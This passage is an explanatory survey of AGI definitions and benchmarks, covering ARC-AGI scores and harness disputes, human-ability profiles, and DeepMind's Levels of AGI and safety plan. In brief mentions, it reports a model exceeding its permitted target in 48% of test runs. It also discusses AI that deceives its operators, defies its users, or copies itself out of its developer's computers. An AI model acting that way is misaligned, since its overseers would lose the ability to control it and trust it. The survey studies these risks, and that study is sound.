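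ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, keeping the grids but using rules with several steps or interacting parts. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer could have a model invent such puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat until the examples cover nearly every kind of puzzle. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes this has happened with both grid versions, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini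 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The private games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones so that they are harder to prepare for.

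The score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula counts only moves in the game, so extra thinking does not lower the score.

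The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median performance of those who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means playing every game about as efficiently as the people who succeeded at it, which few individuals would manage. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

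### How the scores rose in 2026

When the foundation tried out three of the games in 2025, the best AI entry scored 12.58%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, took the gap between this score and the human players' results as evidence that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. The best large model scored only 0.5% on the full test at launch, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The gap then closed within months. Where a model has two scores below, one is from ARC Prize and the other is from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

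| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### The dispute over the harness

At launch, the foundation barred specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard because their designers can write game strategies into them. It had evidence for this concern from tests of Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another it scored 0% with and without the harness.

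In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues later described a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The harness reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models. When a game went badly, they reran it with a second model and kept the better score. The foundation does not accept results on the public games as a measure of progress towards AGI, because system designers can study those games in advance.

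OpenAI instead objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from only a list of past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of cutting it. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

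ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. Since the model could work out the games with the adapter, it seems to have lost most of the points under the standard harness through forgetting.

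The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the software around the model. This is partly right, because the adapter made the difference, but it contains no knowledge of the games, and every idea it preserves came from the model. In Chollet's theory, an "intelligent system" includes the rule by which it updates itself after feedback, and Chollet explicitly counts memory as part of intelligence. A harness that deletes reasoning between moves therefore disables part of what the test is supposed to measure. A harness that contains a designer's strategy for the games, by contrast, adds priors, which lower the score in Chollet's formula. By this standard, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's ability to learn.

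The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the choice of harness can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about eleven points on the standard harness and loses by about two on the scores ARC Prize lists for adapted harnesses. Which model counts as more intelligent therefore depends on the harness, much as it depends on the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's definition.

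### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize would call a system AGI if it could "acquire any skill a human can" and needed no more experience than people do. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

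ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust the model's ability to build a picture of an unfamiliar world would be. "Any skill a human can" covers learning to run a school or calm a frightened patient, and nobody can infer those abilities from performance on a set of grid games without evidence that it predicts them. Chollet (2019) said that a good benchmark should provide this kind of evidence.

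The test also measures only part of the formula. Counting actions captures experience during the game but leaves out priors. Chollet advised against giving such a test to systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, which includes any model trained on much of the internet. Keeping words and cultural symbols out of the games reduces this advantage, but nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how many similar games were in its training data.

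The score also leaves out computation, so for now "efficient" means only that the model needed few moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished. Chollet had listed computing, time and energy as possible additions to the formula.

The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target, and it responds to high scores by designing harder tests. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

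### Wang, Bennett and superhuman adaptable intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in this sense has limited memory and computing power, has to respond in time, and may face situations it isn't prepared for. Because the definition requires these limits, AIXI, which needs unlimited computation, doesn't qualify however much reward it would earn.

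The standard harness gets more credit under Wang's definition than under Chollet's, because a model that can't keep everything has to choose what to write down, and choosing well is part of adapting with too little memory. ARC Prize's competition for outside teams is even closer to what Wang describes, since entries run offline with limited hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with one graphics processor and nine hours. The entry does no training on the test games. Its agents try a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out.

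Michael Timothy Bennett, another AGI researcher, also treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Frieder's agents do a little of what a scientist does, but a game's designers have already decided that there is something to find and what counts as finding it. A scientist has to choose the question, and may spend years on one with no answer. Bennett's standard is therefore harder to meet than ARC-AGI-3, and much harder to turn into a score. It may also demand more than human-level ability, since most people are not scientists.

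In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed replacing AGI as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They define this as AI that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

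Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues say he is good only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied to this line of argument that the brain is general because, like a universal computer, it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

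They seem right about this, but it weakens the concept of AGI less than they suppose. "As broad as a person" can be a clear standard even if people are narrow compared with everything an intelligence could do. Chollet had already said that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. This disagreement is mostly about the word "general", but Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, and that copying humans is too modest a goal.

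Their own definition is also incomplete, because someone has to decide which tasks are "important", just as someone has to choose the values in Chollet's formula. To check that a system can exceed people at all the important tasks, an evaluator would need a long and growing list of tests, and they object to definitions based on performance for the same reason.

### A slow learner with dangerous skills

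Suppose a system is slow to learn anything new, but its developers have already spent heavily training it to break into computer networks. Chollet's formula gives it a low score, because a system that can do a task from the start has little left to generalise. But the harm to a hacked network doesn't depend on how much training the attack required. The developers also pay for the training only once, since every copy of the system has the skill.

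GPT-5.6 Sol came fairly close to this in July 2026. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but Willison gives its score on ExploitBench, a test of computer-security skills, as 78.5%. The example is imperfect because the harness explains part of the low score. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, though, the model got 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Anyone who used ARC-AGI-3 to judge how dangerous the model was would have ranked it below an ordinary member of the public, even though most people have no hacking skills.

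Learning efficiency is no better a guide to propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. In this one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, a far better learner by ARC Prize's measure, never did.

How well a system learns still matters for risk. Skill that comes from extensive training rather than efficient learning can be brittle, as opponents of OpenAI Five found, so defenders who change their methods may defeat an attacker that can't adapt without retraining. An efficient learner could adjust during the attack. It could also pick up dangerous skills after release that it lacked when its developers tested it, making their list of its capabilities soon out of date.

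## General intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of one ability, learning, whereas psychologists measure many abilities when they test people's intelligence. A typical test has the examinee define words, repeat digits backwards, rotate shapes mentally and search for symbols under a time limit. The examiner then reports a score for each kind of ability and an overall score. Since October 2025, two groups of researchers have tried to define or measure AGI in much the same way.

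### From correlated scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests and named it the *positive manifold*. They could have found the opposite, since practicing one skill leaves less time to practice others.

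Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such correlations by a small number of unseen quantities, called factors. For example, vocabulary and puzzle scores might correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.63, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.56 (0 means no relation, and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together). If a single factor explains these correlations, each one equals the product of the two tests' *loadings*, which are their correlations with the factor. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for puzzles and 0.7 for arithmetic reproduce all three figures. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary and 49% for arithmetic.

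Three loadings can easily fit three correlations, so the real evidence comes from large batteries of tests, where a few factors have to account for hundreds of correlations. A single factor cannot account for all of them. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate with each other more than a general factor predicts. Analysts therefore add a factor for each cluster of related tests. These factors also correlate, so analysts apply the same method to them, and the factor at the top of the resulting hierarchy is *g*, for general intelligence.

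The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. General intelligence (*g*) is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities, which include smell and touch. Some psychologists criticize the theory, but nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

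A factor describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no *g*, though nobody would be any less able. The correlations also don't identify their cause, which could be one underlying resource or separate abilities that help each other develop.

### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include McGrew, Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They score AI against this definition by adapting human tests of ten broad abilities. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

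| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
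| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

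The columns add up to 27 and 57. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.

The ten abilities are adapted from McGrew's sixteen. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and physical coordination, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They merged two kinds of speed into one ability and split long-term memory, which McGrew lists as one ability, into storage and retrieval.

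Both models have a *jagged profile*, meaning abilities far above human level in some areas and well below it in others. GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but zero for storage because it could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. The table shows only part of the jaggedness, because no ability can earn more than ten points. A model that was good at calculus would get the same full marks for mathematics as one that outdid every mathematician.

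Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A developer can compensate for missing memory storage by feeding the model an entire project's files each time it runs, or compensate for unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. They argue that the first workaround is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and that the second is no substitute for remembering experiences.

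The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they mean more than having a college degree, and full marks require mastery of everything in the battery, including calculus, rhythm and reaction time. Many graduates would fall short, so a system could fail to qualify as AGI on a test that most people would also fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for specifying whom to compare machines with and for building on a century of test design. It finds one important ambiguity, which is whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

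Anyone can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, but two graders may reach different totals. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is a year out of date. Durable memory is worth ten points, but GPT-5 was only three points short of full marks for reasoning, so later progress on reasoning puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 would not raise the score much.

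### What an average assumes

Adding up the ten scores lets a point in mathematics fully make up for a point lost in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, comparing a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. They point out that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

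*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further and replaces the total with a score based on a family of averages. Each average raises the ten scores to a power p, takes their arithmetic mean, and then takes the p-th root. The result is the ordinary arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Lower values of p give weak abilities more influence, and at very low values the average approaches the weakest score. Fourati computes the average for every p between −1 and 1 and reports the mean of the results, which is the area under the curve of average against p, divided by the width of the range.

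| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Judgement about compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | A point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in any other |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | Doubling one ability makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | No strength makes up for any weakness |
| Fourati's area measure | 7% | 24% | Strengths make up for weaknesses to some extent, averaged over many views of how far |

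Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but that figure depends mostly on the value used to replace scores of zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formulas from breaking down. Using a thousandth would give about 31%, using a billionth would give about 8%, and leaving the zeros in place would give 0%.

The area measure is more stable. Fourati used the older scores that gave GPT-5 58%; the current scores yield an area score of about 23%, or about 22% with true zeros. But the measure rises sharply when a zero becomes positive. If GPT-5's storage score rose from zero to 1% of the human level, its area score would rise from about 23% to 36%, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point. Fourati describes a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else, which would have an area score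 of about 54%. Such large increases are reasonable if the first trace of lasting memory transforms what a system can do, but hard to defend if it means remembering one item from a grocery list.

Fourati justifies strictness partly by the way human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and people with extreme imbalances tend to have trouble functioning. This is a good argument about memory, since someone who can form no new memories usually needs help with daily life even if their other abilities are strong. But it fails for hearing, because a deaf adult would lose most or all of the points for auditory processing and could get a geometric mean of zero despite plainly having general intelligence. Whether a zero is disabling depends on which ability it is, and changing the exponent can't account for that.

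The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list of abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition but none for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing the separate sounds in words. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60% to almost nothing, and its reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if the sub-skills count equally. Fourati takes this to mean that even 24% is too generous. One could equally conclude that almost everyone would score zero on some skill if the list were divided finely enough.

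As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of a human profile do not share a unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

A system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under all these averages, so the choice of average does not affect whether a system is AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It changes estimates of how far away AGI is, because the same model can score more than 50% under one average and 0% under another.

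### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues, in their March 2026 framework for Google DeepMind, avoid the problem by not combining the scores. They also use a different list, of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

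Hendrycks and colleagues give knowledge of the world a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues count it as only a part of memory. They don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it separately. GPT-5 would probably look weaker on their list than on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, because school subjects, its best area, make up less of it.

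The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and a third party should check them and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

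The human sample is the main improvement on the earlier definition, which bases its 100% mark on a description of what an educated person can do. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts, including that definition, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

They describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half can differ from one faculty to the next. A system just above the median in every faculty matches a person in all ten only if that person is below the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would be below the median in all ten, and one in eleven would be above it in all ten. The positive manifold makes people who are above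 the median in everything more common than they would be if the faculties were unrelated, but they are still a minority, and a machine that meets this standard has more even abilities than most of the people it is compared with.

The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe imaginary systems. The researchers also announced a contest to get the missing tests built, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

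The contest has mostly produced tests rather than measurements of AGI. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering benchmarks for metacognition and executive functions with a partner and winning a track prize for the executive functions benchmark. In *Prajna-Bench*, another entrant, raman369ai (2026), asked seven models 100 metacognition questions each. Scores ranged from 0.30 for Google's small Gemma-3-27B to 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results like these could become part of a profile once a broad sample of adults had taken the same test. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, critics of the judging dismissed one of the grand prize winners as AI-written.

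In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a benchmark of 544 simple everyday questions, aimed at the low points of the jagged profile (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). A model has to answer each question correctly every time it is asked (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that is right 95% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Burnell and colleagues had listed this randomness as a source of uncertainty in their profiles, but it is also a property of the system that matters to anyone relying on it.

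### Human tests and human lists

Psychologists trust a short memory test because they know what else tends to go with a good or bad result in people. That knowledge may not apply to machines. In people, limited working memory holds back reasoning, so those who do well on one usually do well on the other. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very surprising in a person. GPT-4's memory score is probably high because a language model can refer back to the text in its input, so repeating a list is easy for it. The test, which has good construct validity for people, therefore has much less for GPT-4.

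Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They use many narrow tasks, so that a trick that works on one will fail on others, and they advise graders to rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them. They treat good results on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions help establish that a system can really do a task, but not that doing the task indicates anything further.

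Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, consider only what a system accomplishes, not how. Suppose a chatbot saves a grocery list to a file and reads it back the next day. Under their approach, this can count as memory, as long as the people in the comparison could take notes too. Hendrycks and colleagues would be inclined to call it a workaround. Burnell and colleagues' view seems right for deciding whether the chatbot can help with the shopping, but it gives up the usual reason for testing people, which is to predict how they will do on untested tasks. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how a machine's score on each faculty relates to its performance in real work.

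A list of human abilities may also be the wrong one for assessing AI. AI systems can perceive with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and they take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop others missing from their list. The best defence of a human list is that AGI usually means matching people, so human abilities are by definition the right ones to measure. But such a list is a poor guide to danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer theirs as one, since they define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately.

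Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and concede that other schemes could be reasonable. Equal weighting is not fully neutral, because the total depends on how the abilities are divided. If they had kept long-term memory as a single ability, as McGrew does, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same CHC theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a system with flawless reasoning and no body would get 50%. CHC theory doesn't determine which weighting is right. Its loadings measure how closely a test follows the differences between people, so a skill that everyone shares, such as recognising a familiar face, may hardly register however much people depend on it. Publishing a profile of separate scores avoids the need for weights, but the problem returns when someone asks which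 of two systems is closer to AGI.

### A general factor in AI models

Because *g* comes from correlations across people, researchers can look for an equivalent in AI by giving many tests to many models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI capabilities correlate highly with the computation used in training. Models trained with more computation tended to be better at many things, as we would expect if AI had its own positive manifold.

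Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether such results indicate general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a system has been taught. This is a fair question because a larger training run usually also covers more text on every subject. Suppose that a model's skills in law and chemistry came from separate parts of its training data. Both would still improve whenever a company bought more computers and collected more text, so they would correlate across models even if they had nothing in common within any model. Schooling could produce the same kind of correlation in people, but psychologists can at least compare people with similar schooling. Comparing models trained with equal computation on the same data would be more informative, but companies seldom publish enough to allow this. Many models are also variants of one another, so they are not independent in the way that people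 in a sample are.

Even a strong general factor would be compatible with a jagged profile, because factor analysis depends only on how scores vary around each test's average. If three models scored 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in reading maps, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and a single factor would explain all the differences. Yet the best model would be excellent at mathematics and very poor at reading maps.

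Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all the models share, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of models like these would have to leave storage out. It could then find a general factor in the remaining scores.

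## Levels of performance, generality and autonomy

A scale of levels is a compromise between a profile of ten scores, which is awkward to quote in a law or a news report, and a single threshold for AGI, which leaves out most of what people want to know about a system. The best-known scale comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". It grades systems by performance and generality together, and uses a separate scale for autonomy. Burnell and colleagues treat these levels as a first step towards measuring AGI and add their own list of mental faculties.

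### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* A system qualifies by what it can do. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. *Generality and performance.* A definition needs both. Agüera y Arcas had counted the chatbots of 2023 as AGI because of their range, and Morris and colleagues object that the models were not reliable enough.
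3. *Cognitive tasks, not physical ones.* A system doesn't need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. One of Marcus's proposed tests, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, is therefore not required.
4. *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could do a job counts even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace.
5. *Ecological validity.* Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if such tests are harder to automate.
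6. *The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.* A definition should have levels.

Judging a system by its potential can give a different rating from testing it under realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert, but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

Their grid has five levels of performance above "no AI", and two columns for generality. The examples date from 2023.

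| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator | Online crowds of human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
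| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet (superintelligence) |

Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can match, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but was at the emerging level for most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed it as emerging AGI.

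Further up the general column, a system would be an expert AGI (level 3) if it drafted contracts better than 90% of lawyers, read scans better than 90% of radiologists, and did about as well at most other mental work. It would still qualify if it lost every chess game to Stockfish and wrote poor poetry.

The grid also helps translate between definitions. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas's idea of AGI to the emerging level, Legg's to the competent level, and the one in OpenAI's charter to the exceptional level. Two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI could then agree that it was at level 1. This wouldn't satisfy Bach, because he considers how much text a system had to read, and the first principle excludes facts about process.

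### A separate scale for autonomy

The autonomy scale describes the role people give a system. Morris and colleagues attach examples of new risks to each step.

| Level | Division of labour | Example | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond those that already exist |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates parts of it | Grammar checker | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
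| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Chess training partner | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it | Scientific discovery | Mass job loss, widespread ennui |
| 5. Agent | AI works alone | Autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

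Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much autonomy to give a system. A general system with expert-level skills could run a legal department or only check a lawyer's spelling. Morris and colleagues think low autonomy will often be the better choice, for example in education, however capable AI becomes.

The link they draw between capability and autonomy is rough. They expect full autonomy mainly from exceptional AGI or superintelligence, yet a driverless taxi works almost alone and can do little except drive. Their definition of the top level, Level 5, is also odd. It implicitly assumes that a fully autonomous system does what people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should, although they list misalignment as one of the risks at that level. A system that works alone and defies its users has no obvious place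 on the scale. Level 5 seems to describe a role people might want to give a system rather than how far the system actually acts without them.

### Planning for exceptional AGI

Morris and colleagues also connect risk to the performance levels. They expect harm from all narrow systems, and from general systems below the expert level, to come mostly from what people do with them. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. They associate most concerns about human extinction and similar catastrophes with the exceptional and superhuman levels, where a system might outperform its operators and deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

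They add that the order in which a system acquires its skills matters. A strong grasp of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that has not yet developed strong ethical reasoning. This makes it hard to infer risk from level alone, because two systems at the same level may have acquired different skills first.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, addresses exceptional AGI, level 4 on the grid. Different harms require different capabilities, so Shah and colleagues could not name a single level at which the risks appear. They chose level 4 to give the discussion a concrete example.

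The choice fits their assumption of "approximate continuity", that AI will not suddenly become much more capable when inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, since AI may speed up AI research. But if there are no large jumps, developers can prepare for the capabilities they foresee and wait for more evidence about stronger ones. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work, though they see nothing that would stop AI at the human level.

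Shah and colleagues also postponed work on *goal drift*, in which a system that learns a great deal while in use ends up with different goals. One reason was that AI seemed weak at this kind of learning, for which they cited ARC-AGI as a benchmark. They advised monitoring the skill so that they would know if this changed, and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026 weaken this reason for waiting. The scores do not settle another of their arguments, which concerned how much step-by-step reasoning current model designs allow.

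The performance level has little practical effect in the plan. To prevent misuse, DeepMind first tests whether a model has specific dangerous capabilities and adds protections if it does, so a model well below level 4 could require them. A system's tools also affect its risk. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned system could more easily copy itself out of its developer's computers if it had software for scanning networks. Giving it that software might not change its performance level.

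The plan also excludes *structural risks*, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. Morris and colleagues had associated risks of this kind, such as job displacement, with the lower level of expert AGI. The plan's preparation for level 4 therefore leaves out some risks that could arise before that level.

### Profiles of AI agents

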